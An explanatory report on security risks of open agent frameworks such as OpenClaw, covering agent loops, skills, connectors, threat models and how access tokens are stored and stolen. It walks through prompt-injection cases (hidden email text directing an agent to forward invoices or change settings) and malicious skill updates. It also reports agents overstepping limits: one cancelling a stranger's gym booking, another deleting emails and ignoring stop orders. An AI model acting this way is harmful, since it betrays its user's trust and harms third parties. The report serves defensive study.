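# Security risks of open AI agent frameworks that hold user credentials and data

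## What open agent frameworks are and what access they are given

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, accounts and memory so it can carry out tasks. For example, a user can write "move my three o'clock to Thursday" in a chat app, and the agent will update the calendar. In an open framework, anyone may read, alter and run the code. OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025, is the best documented of these. Many of its users have it organise their inbox, manage their calendar or write code, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026).

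Such an agent poses a security risk because its job requires standing access to its user's accounts, and its next action depends on how a model interprets text, much of it written by strangers.

### The path of one request

In an invented example, Nora works for a twelve-person web design firm and runs OpenClaw on her work laptop. She has connected it to her work email and calendar, and to the firm's team chat and code repository. She asks it over Telegram to move Thursday's client call to Friday and let the client know.

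Her message goes first to the gateway, the always-running process that receives messages and runs the agent. OpenClaw's documentation page *Gateway architecture* describes one gateway per computer, which maintains the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and other messaging services. The desktop app, browser interface and phones also connect to it, and phones can give the agent access to their camera, screen recording and location. By default, the gateway listens only on the computer's own internal address, so other machines cannot reach it.

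By default, a stranger who messages the agent directly cannot chat with it until the operator (the person or team that runs the agent and has the authority to configure it) approves a pairing code. This check applies only to chat, so people can send emails that the agent later opens without being approved.

The gateway then starts a run, following the steps described in OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. OpenClaw assembles the model's input: the framework's base instructions, a list of the available skills, some standing files, the conversation so far and Nora's new message. It sends all this to the model, which in most set-ups runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

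The model returns either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for the framework to run a tool with particular parameters. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, the framework intercepts the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation as a new message. The model then uses that message to produce its next output. In Nora's case, the first tool call looks up Thursday's events, and the second changes the date of one of them.

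To make that change, the calendar tool sends Nora's access token to the calendar company's server. The token is a string that lets whoever holds it act on an account without the password. The server checks the token and moves the event, but it cannot tell whether Nora wanted the change. A third tool call emails the client, the model writes "done", the gateway delivers that message to Telegram, and OpenClaw saves the transcript.

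One message can trigger many turns of this loop. The default time limit for a run is 48 hours, according to the October 2026 documentation. Nous Research's *Agent loop*, which documents the Hermes Agent framework, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which covers that company's kit for building agents, describe the same cycle. Weaknesses that come from the cycle itself are therefore not unique to OpenClaw.

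### Tools, add-ons and tokens

What the loop can do depends on its tools. When the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked his OpenClaw agent to list its tools on 1 February, the list included reading, writing and editing files, running shell commands, searching the web, fetching pages and controlling a browser. The shell tool matters most because it lets an agent do nearly anything its user could do by typing commands. According to its README, OpenClaw runs tools in the main session directly on the host computer unless the operator configures a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach.

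Users extend the agent with add-ons. A skill is an add-on made mainly of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells the agent how to do a task. Whoever writes a skill is therefore writing instructions for other people's agents. OpenClaw's *Skills* describes a skill as a folder with a SKILL.md file, which opens with a name and a description and continues in ordinary prose, for instance "when the user asks for an image, use the image tool". The April 2026 version of *Skills* adds that the framework puts only each skill's name, description and file location into the model's input. The model can open the whole file when a task requires it.

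Nora has three skills installed. One sorts her inbox each morning, another drafts agendas for the meetings in her calendar, and the third writes a weekly summary of changes to the code repository. The first came with OpenClaw. She found the other two in a registry, and she has never met their authors.

A plug-in is add-on code that runs inside the framework. OpenClaw's *Plugins* advises users to "treat plugin installs like running code". This is literally true of native plug-ins, which the framework loads into its own process. The mail company Nylas offers a plug-in that gives the agent tools for listing messages, and the operator can label accounts "work" and "personal".

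That plug-in also serves as a connector, a component that links the agent to an outside service. Many connectors, including Nora's link to the code repository, are servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools and data to agents. An MCP server declares what its tools take in and return. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that the server does not declare what else it can do, so one that offers file search may also run arbitrary commands, and the protocol has no mechanism to detect this.

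A registry is a public catalogue from which users install skills or plug-ins. OpenClaw's registry is ClawHub, where Nora installed each of her two skills with one command. Users can also install from a Git repository or a folder on their own disk.

A token's scope is the set of actions it permits a connector to take in an account. With a read-only calendar token, a connector can list Nora's meetings but not move them. Nora wanted her meetings moved, so she granted a broader scope. She did the same for each of her other accounts because she wanted changes made there too.

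| Account | What the scope permits | Why Nora granted it |
|---|---|---|
| Work mail | Read, send and delete | Sorting the inbox, answering clients |
| Calendar | Read and change events | Moving meetings, drafting agendas |
| Team chat | Read her channels and post as her | Catching up, passing on news |
| Code repository | Read and write code | Weekly summaries, small fixes |

The tokens limit what the agent can do in those accounts, and the text it reads influences what it does within those limits. This makes prompt injection possible, where someone places text in what an agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) locates the danger at the point where the framework adds outside content to the model's input without properly separating untrusted data from legitimate instructions. Suppose a stranger sends Nora an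 email with a line of white text on a white background, asking her assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. Nora can't see the line, but the inbox skill has the model read the whole message. If the model treats the line as an instruction, the agent forwards the invoices using the same steps and the same valid token as it did for the rescheduled call.

### What "open" means here

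OpenClaw's code is open under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. Its add-ons, called skills, are also open in that anyone may publish them. When Bhardwaj described ClawHub in February 2026, it required no formal review, signature or declaration of capabilities before a skill was published, and an installed skill ran with all of the agent's privileges. Anthropic moderated the skills in its own official repository, but nothing there formally limited what a skill could do once it ran.

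The user also chooses the model and the host. Wang and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qianwen among the models that OpenClaw can call. OpenClaw also works with models that run on the user's own machine. The host may be a laptop, a rented server or a small computer bought for the purpose.

Because users configure open frameworks themselves, two people who use OpenClaw may have different add-ons and different models, which vary in their resistance to hostile text, and one person may have a sandbox while the other has none. A security test of one set-up therefore gives only limited information about another. Companies that sell a closed product can make these choices for all their customers. When Willison tried a remote-control feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in February 2026, he had to approve every new action, and the option that normally skips those approvals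 appeared to have no effect.

### OpenClaw's first year

The project began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a command-line tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison traced its later names through the code's version history. It became CLAWDIS in early December, and by 19 December its README described a personal AI assistant. It was renamed Clawdbot in January, Moltbot on 27 January after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, and OpenClaw three days later. Security reports from that winter can therefore refer to the same software as Clawdbot, Moltbot or OpenClaw.

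On 15 February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). The foundation has since been set up as an American non-profit. OpenClaw's announcement of its founding names OpenAI as a major donor and leaves technical decisions with Steinberger.

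OpenClaw released version 2.0 on 30 August. According to the account it published that day, the release contained over 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) from 933 contributors, roughly half of all those the project had ever merged. The maintainers had already shipped 106 releases in the previous 230 days, nearly one every two days. At that pace, a finding about OpenClaw's security is of little use without a version number, and a user who skips updates for a month would miss about 14 releases.

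Nobody has published a reliable count of how many people keep an OpenClaw agent running with real accounts attached. The project's public GitHub repository had over 114,000 stars around the start of February, 196,000 by the middle of that month and more than 330,000 by May, but a star is only a bookmark, and many people who add one never install the software. In its summer 2026 announcement, the foundation cited 4.5 million new "claws" every week without defining the term. These can hardly be separate people, since that rate would add up to about 234 million in a year. It seems more likely that the figure counts newly created agents, many of them short-lived.

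"Claw" has become a general term for agents that mostly run on personal hardware, take instructions through messaging apps and can work to a schedule. Willison credits this usage to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote in February that he was wary of running OpenClaw and pointed to NanoClaw. NanoClaw's core was then about 4,000 lines of code, short enough for one person to read, and it runs everything in containers, a common form of sandbox, by default. Hermes Agent is another alternative to OpenClaw. Large companies have also built products on OpenClaw, and these can inherit its flaws. Nvidia's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw together with a runtime meant to confine it, and Microsoft based its Scout agents on OpenClaw's code.

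### Why people grant the access

The foundation's examples are modest. In one, the agent watches a parent's inbox for messages from the school and sends a Telegram note when homework is due. In another, a brother texts to ask which iPad the user bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt in the user's email and answers him. The agent cannot do the second task without permission both to search a private mailbox and to write to somebody in the user's name.

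Small firms do work this way. In *Weekly Update 497*, Troy Hunt writes that he uses an OpenClaw bot to help catalogue and process data breaches, and that a colleague uses hers to crawl all of the business's content for inconsistencies. He had spent US$854 on Claude in a couple of weeks and compared that with the cost of an employee. The comparison also applies to access, because an assistant who isn't allowed to open the mail or change the calendar saves little time.

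Nora could reduce her risk by withdrawing some of the agent's scopes. If it had read-only access to her calendar, it would tell her when the client call was, and she would move it herself. Even the school-mail example, which is about the smallest useful setup, gives one model access to text written by outsiders, a private mailbox and a way to send messages.

An agent can also reach accounts its user did not have in mind. In August 2026 Willison quoted an OpenClaw agent, which had found that an Australian gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent cancelled the reservation of the first person on the waiting list, which moved its user from fourth place to third.

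An agent can also harm its user without an attacker. In February, OpenClaw user Summer Yue told her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the framework summarises a long conversation to fit the model's input, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent began deleting emails and continued after she sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, so she eventually ran to the computer. Her limit existed only in the conversation, whereas a mail server enforces an access token's scope regardless of what is in the model's input. A read-only token would have prevented the deletions, but it would also have prevented the agent from clearing the inbox after she approved.

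## Threat models: who is trusted and who is assumed hostile

A threat model describes what a system has to protect and from whom. It covers the assets, the attackers and their abilities, the entry points they can use to reach the system, and the trust boundaries between parties the system trusts and parties it must defend against. Nora's assets include the firm's mail and code, her access tokens and the power to write to clients in her name. The entry points include her Telegram chat, every email the agent opens, the team chat, web pages and the skills she installed. The position of the trust boundary matters most in practice, because it determines whether a mishap counts as a flaw in the software or a consequence of how someone set it up.

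Four invented mishaps help in comparing the models:

- **Hidden text:** a stranger's email contains invisible text that tells the agent to forward last month's invoices.
- **Bad update:** the author of the agenda skill publishes an update that copies Nora's access tokens to a server.
- **Curious colleague:** Tom, whom Nora has allowed to message the agent, asks it what the firm's owner wrote to her about salaries.
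- **Lost instruction:** the framework summarises a long conversation and drops Nora's order to ask before deleting mail, as happened to Summer Yue.

### OpenClaw's own trust model

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* (September 2026 version) draws one trust boundary around each gateway. The boundary includes the operator, or a team whose members trust one another, as well as the host computer and any devices paired with the gateway. Anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration files counts as a trusted operator. People who distrust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or at least under separate user accounts.

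Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use tools. If Tom can message Nora's agent, he can have it search her mail with her token. Giving him a separate session does not change this, because the session key only routes messages and grants no permissions. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can also read and search the transcripts of every other session on the gateway. Under this threat model, Tom's salary question is not an attack, because Nora allowed him to message her agent.

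By default, the agent can also run commands on the host computer without asking for approval. The maintainers describe this as intentional for a trusted operator. Operators can turn on approval prompts to help catch unintended commands, but the maintainers do not present these prompts as a way to isolate hostile users from one another.

OpenClaw's guidance puts the defences in a fixed order:

1. **Identity first:** decide who can talk to the agent, for example through pairing codes.
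2. **Scope next:** decide where the agent can act, using group rules, tool restrictions, sandboxes and device permissions.
3. **Model last:** assume that someone can manipulate the model, and limit the damage this can do.

The reasoning is that most failures are mundane cases in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." A pairing check gives the same answer every time, but a model that refuses a hostile request may obey a reworded version of it.

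Pairing covers only chat, though, so checking identity does not protect against the hidden text. OpenClaw acknowledged this gap in the May 2026 version of its security documentation, which also described prompt injection as unsolved and system prompt instructions as "soft guidance only". Nora's protection then depends on scope, meaning limits on what a manipulated model can do. Setting those limits is largely left to her, since two of the strongest controls, the sandbox and command approvals, are off by default.

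### Reports that the maintainers close

The trust model also settles which security reports lead to a fix. The September list names ten kinds that the maintainers close without action:

- prompt injection that does not get past a policy, a login check or a sandbox
- attacks that assume hostile users on one shared gateway or configuration
- operators reading sessions and chat history through the normal functions
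- complaints that session keys do not authorise individual users
- the default that lets agents on one gateway read each other's sessions and exchange messages
- missing web protections on a gateway that only its own computer can reach
- missing signature checks on a Discord entry point that the code does not contain
- claims that device pairing should work as a second approval step for each command
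- the default that approves a new device after verifying its key over SSH, a protocol for secure remote login
- the optional setting that approves new devices from network addresses the operator has listed

The May list had eight of these. The maintainers have since added the default access between sessions and the SSH check.

Maintainers have a reasonable case for closing reports of pure prompt injection. Every agent that reads outside text is exposed to it, and another demonstration that a model obeyed a hostile email does not give them specific code to fix. They also have limited time. OpenClaw says on its trust page that it gives low priority to reports without reproduction steps, demonstrated impact and advice on a fix, citing the volume of AI-generated scanner findings as a reason.

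Readers can mistake "not a vulnerability" for "not dangerous". If the hidden text makes Nora's agent forward the invoices, she has lost them, but a report would be closed because the agent used a tool she enabled and a token she granted. Anyone who judges OpenClaw by counting its published security advisories will therefore miss this kind of theft.

### When an injection becomes a vulnerability

OpenClaw's maintainers defend the boundary between the model and the operator's settings. One tool, reserved for the owner's agent, can change the framework's configuration. To stop a manipulated model from using it to weaken security, the code refused changes to a list of protected settings. The maintainers updated this list by hand, and it fell behind as the framework gained new settings.

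*OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr) describes a vulnerability that it rates as high severity. A model under an attacker's influence could change settings for command execution, network encryption, credential forwarding and the operator's own policies, and the changes could survive a restart.

If the hidden text had told Nora's agent to alter one of those settings instead of forwarding invoices, the sender, the email and the model's mistake would have been the same, but the model would have violated a restriction that the code was supposed to enforce. The advisory explains the rating on the grounds that the model is "not a trusted principal", meaning that the system should not treat its requests as the operator's.

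Version 2026.4.23 switched from listing the settings an agent may not change to listing the ones it may. The list contains a few prompt and model settings and the rules for when the agent must be mentioned by name before it replies. The tool refuses all other changes, so a setting that the maintainers forget to list stays locked.

This fix closes one route, but a shell command running under Nora's account could presumably still edit OpenClaw's configuration file, which is in the user's home folder, without using the configuration tool. The fix therefore probably matters most to operators who have also restricted or sandboxed the shell.

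### Where the project's accounts differ

In a broader draft threat model from February, OpenClaw (2026) excludes nothing from scope and draws five trust boundaries, around channel access, sessions, tool execution, outside content and the supply of skills. The draft uses ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. OpenClaw rates the remaining risk from prompt injection in direct messages as critical, because the defences detected suspicious text without blocking it. It rates the risk from injection through fetched content, which includes Nora's email, as high. The project therefore regards injection as one of its worst risks but still closes most reports of it. These positions are compatible because the draft ranks dangers, while the September list is used to sort bug reports.

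*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that a MITRE team mapped OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS to find chokepoints, the techniques that adversaries rely on. A defence at one of these could interrupt several kinds of attack.

In late May, the trust page stated that OpenClaw by default denied commands outside an approved list and prompted the user. According to the documentation from early May, however, OpenClaw allowed these commands by default without prompting, and the September version still gives that default. An operator who had read only the trust page could have wrongly expected a prompt before such a command ran.

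### The lethal trifecta

A much shorter model needs no knowledge of OpenClaw's settings. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argued that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. The untrusted content can carry the attacker's instructions, which the model cannot reliably distinguish from the user's.

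Nora's mail connector has all three capabilities by itself. Strangers can write to her inbox, the inbox holds the firm's correspondence, and the agent can send mail. Removing the agent's permission to send mail would help less than expected, because any tool that makes a web request can also send data out. Even an image that loads automatically or a link that Nora clicks can leak data this way.

Willison listed 17 products and features in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub's official MCP server. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. Users of open frameworks cannot count on that remedy, because they may combine tools from several suppliers. Nora picked her mail connector, browser tool and skills from different suppliers, and none of them controls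 the combination. Willison was sceptical of products that promise to filter out 95 per cent of attacks, because he considers 95 per cent a failing grade in web security.

The trifecta is a good quick test for data theft, but it misses many other risks. Hidden text that tells the agent to delete the code repository can do harm without any way to send data out. The bad update may not need to fool the model, because a script inside a skill can copy the tokens itself. The lost instruction involves no attacker. The test is also pass/fail, so an agent that can read one shared calendar and an agent that can read ten years of mail fail it equally.

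### The confused deputy

When the agent forwards the invoices, the mail server accepts the request because the token is valid. Security researchers have called this sort of failure a "confused deputy" since 1988, when Hardy published *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare offered its users a compiler that recorded usage statistics in a protected folder, so the company gave it permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing information.

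Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to specify which to use for each file. Checking for forbidden file names would not have solved it, because other sensitive files existed and some users had good reasons to write to that folder. He favoured capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. A user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not give it one for the billing file without having access to that file.

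Nora's agent is a deputy in the same sense, since it uses her authority while reading other people's words. It is also harder to fix than the compiler. Tymshare's programmers knew which part of the program wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could give each the right authority. A model produces every tool call from one input that mixes Nora's words with the stranger's, and the framework cannot reliably tell whose words caused a particular call.

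Capabilities could still limit the damage. For the rescheduling task, a framework might give the agent access to only Thursday's event and the client's address, so the agent would have no invoices to forward even if it followed the hidden text. It is less clear how to do this for "sort my inbox", where nobody knows in advance which messages the agent will need.

Hardy's account covers more of Nora's mishaps than the trifecta does. Tom uses Nora's authority to get at the salary email. The bad update is a Trojan horse, which Hardy called the companion problem, in which a user gives authority to a program that abuses it. Hardy's account still doesn't cover the lost instruction, because no one else's authority or wishes were involved. A variant of the confused deputy also affects logins to MCP servers.

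### Models that follow the agent's stages and layers

*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's operation into five stages. The framework loads its configuration and add-ons at initialisation, then takes in text at the input stage, reasons over that text and its memory at the inference stage, chooses tools at the decision stage and uses them at the execution stage.

The bad update enters at initialisation. The hidden text enters at input, redirects the agent's choice of tool at the decision stage and causes harm at execution. If it reaches persistent memory, it can also affect later sessions. The lost instruction also fits here, as context drift at the inference stage, which can lead to unintended actions without any attacker.

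Deng and colleagues consider three kinds of attacker: someone who plants hostile content, someone who tampers with add-ons, and a malicious tenant, an authorised user who tries to reach other people's data or run forbidden commands. If Tom were hostile, he would be a malicious tenant. OpenClaw's maintainers would close a report about him because they do not support sharing a gateway with hostile users.

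The paper also counts the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, among the trusted components. This does not contradict the OpenClaw advisory, although it appears to, because Deng and colleagues assume only that nobody has tampered with the model. They still expect hostile text to mislead it. Their analysis therefore leaves out poisoned models, which are a possible problem for people who download a model from a stranger and run it at home.

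A table in the paper matches 15 threats to five layers of defence. Ten threats are covered by only one layer. Prompt injection, for example, is covered only by input filtering, and data theft only by controls on execution. This is little overlap for a paper that argues for overlapping defences, although a real attack passes through several stages, and a later layer may catch what an earlier one missed. The ticks in the table are design goals rather than test results.

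Huang's *OpenClaw Threat Model* (2026) applies MAESTRO, a scheme with seven layers: the model, data, the agent framework, deployment, monitoring, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem. It gives most threats a severity rating and names the source file concerned, which makes it more useful to a developer than the general models. Huang rates the unencrypted storage of tokens and keys as critical, and notes that OpenClaw had no way to detect unusual behaviour while an agent was running, so it would not have alerted Nora that her tokens were gone after the bad update.

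The defences Huang lists call for more caution. Huang counts compaction as protection against gradual manipulation because it removes older text, but in Yue's case it removed the instruction protecting her inbox. Huang also says that each user gets a separate session by default. The May 2026 documentation instead described a single shared session for all direct messages as the default, although setting up OpenClaw from the command line wrote a stricter setting. Because this threat model is tied so closely to the code, it has to be checked against the installed version.

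*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is a broader checklist from OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web security risks. It introduced ten categories and illustrated most of them with incidents from other products. The examples below apply the categories to Nora.

| OWASP category | What it could mean for Nora |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text makes the agent forward invoices |
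| Tool misuse | The agent deletes a project folder while tidying up |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Tom reads her mail through the agent |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agenda skill's update copies her tokens |
| Unexpected code execution | Text on a web page ends up as a shell command |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false "company policy" affects later sessions |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message from a supplier's agent changes an order |
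| Cascading failures | A wrong date spreads to agendas and client emails |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades her to approve a harmful command |
| Rogue agents | The agent pursues its own aim and conceals it |

The categories overlap. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines tool misuse broadly enough to include poisoned inputs and excessive privileges, so the hidden text fits there as well as under goal hijack. The overlap is harmless in a checklist, but two firms counting the same incidents by OWASP category could get different totals. The list also doesn't specify whom to trust. Nora can use it as a reminder to consider Tom, but she still has to decide whether he belongs inside the boundary.

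### From one operator to a team

In early May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation described the software as a personal assistant and assumed "one trusted operator boundary per gateway". It recommended one user per machine, but allowed colleagues to share an agent if they were all within the same trust boundary and used it strictly for business. A shared agent was to run on a dedicated machine, container or virtual machine, with its own accounts. The same page warned against letting everyone in a Slack workspace message an agent, because any of them could then use its tools and perhaps extract the files and credentials it could reach.

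Over the summer, shared use of a gateway went from an exception to part of OpenClaw's standard model. In August, OpenClaw published a guide for teams that presented a shared gateway as right for people who already trust each other, and by September its security overview listed group chats and use by several people as supported. The maintainers kept one boundary per gateway but let a wider group of people inside it.

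OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* introduced optional roles and four permission levels for sessions, from read-only to full access. A role can limit which sessions and agents a person may use, and the operator can also require a sandbox for that person's new sessions. The maintainers note that the role boundary is disabled unless the operator configures it, and they do not present roles as protection against a hostile colleague.

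These changes only partly answer the objection that OpenClaw's model does not describe how companies work. "Mutually trusting" combines whether a colleague is honest with what that colleague is allowed to see, which companies normally treat as separate questions. Everyone at Nora's firm may trust Tom not to steal, but the owner may still not want him to read about salaries. Trusting Tom also means trusting his accounts, so someone who steals his chat password can message the agent as Tom, from inside the boundary.

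For groups that do not trust each other, OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* prescribes a complete gateway for each one, in its own container with its own credentials. The tool for managing these gateways was still experimental in July. Separate gateways protect the groups from one another but not from the host's administrator, who can read all their data. A firm of twelve could run one gateway for the owner and another for the designers, which would keep Tom away from the salary emails if Nora's agent had no access to them either. The firm would then have to update two gateways and look after two sets of tokens.

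The maintainers are open about what they do not support, and a company that follows their advice can build a sensible setup. The objection is stronger for a company that has made no decision. Nora installed OpenClaw herself on a work laptop and connected it to the firm's mail and code. The threat model includes her as the operator, Tom as someone she let in and the stranger as an outsider, but it has no role for an employer whose interests differ from the operator's. In OpenClaw's terms, she is a trusted person configuring her own agent, even if the firm's owner has never heard of it.

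## How access tokens are granted, stored and stolen

Nora connected her agent to the firm's accounts without giving it her passwords. She approved each connector in her browser, and the connector then received a token. A thief who copies one of those tokens can send it to the mail or calendar company himself, without having to trick the agent.

### From the consent screen to the token

Most connectors for mail, calendars and code get their tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account held by another company. For Nora's calendar, the process runs as follows:

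1. **Registration:** the connector's developer registers it with the calendar company, which assigns it a public client ID and records the web address to which users may return after logging in.
2. **Consent:** the connector opens a page on the calendar company's own site. Nora signs in there, so the connector never sees her password. The page lists the scopes that the connector wants, and she clicks "Allow".
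3. **Code:** the calendar company sends her browser back to the registered address with a code that works once and soon expires.
4. **Exchange:** the connector sends this code to the calendar company and receives an access token, usually together with a refresh token.
5. **Use:** the connector attaches the access token to every request, such as the one that moved Thursday's call.
6. **Refresh:** the access token expires, often after about an hour. The connector then uses the refresh token to get a new one, without asking Nora.
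7. **Revocation:** Nora removes the connector in her account settings, or the calendar company cancels the tokens itself.

Nora's only real choice on the consent screen was whether to accept the scopes. The screen named the connector but not the model that would direct it, the skills that would influence the model or the strangers whose emails the model would read. Mail companies tend to define scopes by type of action, such as reading or sending, so she couldn't grant access to only this week's client emails.

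A refresh token is usually more useful to a thief than an access token, because it can be used to get new access tokens for months, while a stolen access token may stop working within an hour. Nora's agent needs a refresh token because it sorts her inbox each morning before she is at her desk.

She connected Telegram and the model without a consent screen, by copying credentials, which were long strings of characters, from web pages into OpenClaw's settings. Credentials like these often have no expiry date, so they work until someone replaces them.

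### Why a copied token works

OAuth tokens are normally bearer tokens, so the calendar company's server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and has a scope that covers the requested action, but it does not check who sent it. Nora needed her password and the code from her phone to sign in at the consent screen, but later requests made with the token require neither.

Some services tie a token to a private key, and the connector must prove that it holds the key each time it uses the token. A thief who copies only the token cannot use it. But if the connector keeps the key in the same folder as the token, a thief will probably copy both.

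Changing a password may not end a thief's access, because the token records a separate permission and the connector does not send the password when it refreshes. Companies differ in which tokens they cancel after a password change. Google cancels refresh tokens that include access to Gmail but can leave tokens for its other services working. If Nora's firm used Google, she might change her password, see the mail connector ask for a new login and wrongly conclude that she had locked the thief out of her calendar too.

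Revoking the connector's access is the more reliable step, though it can take effect late. Some services verify an access token's signature without checking whether it has been revoked, so a stolen token may work until it expires. Revocation also does not protect mail the thief has already copied.

### What each token exposes

The first four rows below cover the accounts that Nora connected. The other three cover credentials that OpenClaw needs in order to run.

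| Token | What a thief could read | What a thief could change | What a thief could reach next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work mail | Her correspondence, including invoices | Send mail as her, delete messages | Accounts that send password-reset links to her address |
| Calendar | Meetings, attendees and call links | Move or cancel meetings, send false invitations | Client calls, through the links |
| Team chat | Her channels | Post as her | Systems whose passwords colleagues have pasted into the chat |
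| Code repository | Code for clients' websites, with its history | Add or alter code | Live websites, if new code goes online automatically |
| Telegram bot | New messages that she sends to the agent | Reply to her as the agent | Whatever she tells the impostor |
| Model key | Perhaps files stored with the model company | Run up charges | Usually little else |
| Gateway | Whatever the agent can read | Whatever the agent can do | All the connected accounts |

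The mail token is the most dangerous of the four account tokens because a thief could use it to get into Nora's accounts at other services. He could request a password reset, read the link in her inbox and delete the message before she sees it. A second login step might stop him, but not if the service sends its codes by email.

The gateway token gives even broader access because its holder can give the agent orders. But under the gateway's default network setting, a thief on another machine needs a separate way to reach the gateway before using the token.

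Narrower scopes would limit a thief just as they limit the agent, but even a read-only calendar token would let the thief see when the firm meets its clients.

### Where OpenClaw keeps credentials

OpenClaw keeps nearly everything in one folder, called .openclaw, in the user's home directory. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises operators to assume that any file there may contain secrets or private data, and it publishes a map of which file holds what:

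| Credential | Usual location |
|---|---|
| WhatsApp login | A credentials file for each account |
| Telegram, Slack and Discord tokens | The main configuration file or environment variables, with other options for some |
| Logins for model companies | A database for each agent |
| Access and refresh tokens for MCP connectors | The gateway's shared database |

The map helps operators plan backups, but it also helps people write infostealers, malware that collects passwords, tokens and keys from a computer and sends them to a thief. An infostealer can copy whatever it finds at a list of known file locations. It doesn't have to interpret the agent's data, because the thief can sort through the results later.

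File permissions offer little protection against infostealers. OpenClaw recommends settings that let only the user's own account open the folder. These would keep out someone with a separate login on Nora's laptop, but an infostealer that Nora runs by mistake has her permissions, so it can open the folder. Full-disk encryption, which OpenClaw also recommends, protects a laptop stolen while switched off, but once Nora has logged in, programs running under her account can read the files.

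In its first months, OpenClaw kept every API key in a single plaintext file that every skill could read, according to the identity company Auth0. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* identifies that file as the main target of ClawHavoc, a campaign that spread malicious skills through ClawHub in early 2026.

### Secret references

OpenClaw's first substantial change was the secret reference, which lets the configuration file point to a key in an environment variable, another file or a password manager instead of containing the key itself. The gateway looks up the key when it starts and holds it in memory. A 26 February version of OpenClaw's *Secrets management* (2026) described the references as optional and added that "plaintext still works".

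References let Nora post her configuration file in a help forum or save it to the firm's repository without accidentally publishing her keys. They protect her much less against someone who can read her files, because a reference may point to another plaintext file on the same disk.

After an operator moves a key, copies may remain in the main configuration file, an older login file, an environment file or a model list that the framework generated. An agent with shell access could read the key from these files. Under OpenClaw's criteria, the move is complete only when the operator has removed the leftover copies, an audit command finds nothing, and any credentials that cannot use references are isolated in some other way.

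Flaws in the code also exposed credentials during this period:

- Before version 2026.2.17, other users of the same computer could read the agent's transcripts, which may include secrets from tool output, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33572* (2026).
- Before version 2026.3.22, a person with read-only operator access could obtain credentials embedded in the addresses of chat channels, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-35644* (2026).
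- Before version 2026.3.31, a request for the configuration could return the private signing key for Nostr, a decentralised messaging protocol, without hiding it. OSV's *CVE-2026-41385* (2026) rates this as high severity.

The last two flaws let a colleague with permission only to view the gateway's settings obtain a credential that worked elsewhere, undermining the limits teams rely on when they grant view-only access.

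### The Secret Store in version 2.0

Version 2.0 added a Secret Store, a shared place on the gateway for keys and other settings. The agent can now ask for a credential by name and give a reason, and the user types the value into a masked prompt that writes it directly to the store. This keeps the value out of the chat, the transcript and the model's input, where it would have ended up if Nora had pasted it into Telegram.

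The day after the release, The Register pointed out that the store was not encrypted at rest, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* also warns that the values are stored unencrypted in the gateway's shared database, protected by file permissions. The same database holds the tokens for MCP connectors, so an infostealer that copied it from Nora's laptop would get both her repository tokens and any stored keys.

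Netlify (2026), a web-hosting company, announced on 17 November that its command-line tool would keep login tokens in the operating system's encrypted keychain on macOS, Windows and Linux. The tool previously kept them on disk.

A keychain would defeat the simplest infostealers and protect old backups, because a copied file is useless without the key that decrypts it. It would do less against malware that keeps running under Nora's account. The gateway has to start without her typing a password, and whatever releases the secrets to it may also release them to other programs running under her account. The Register's criticism is fair, but encryption would only moderately improve security.

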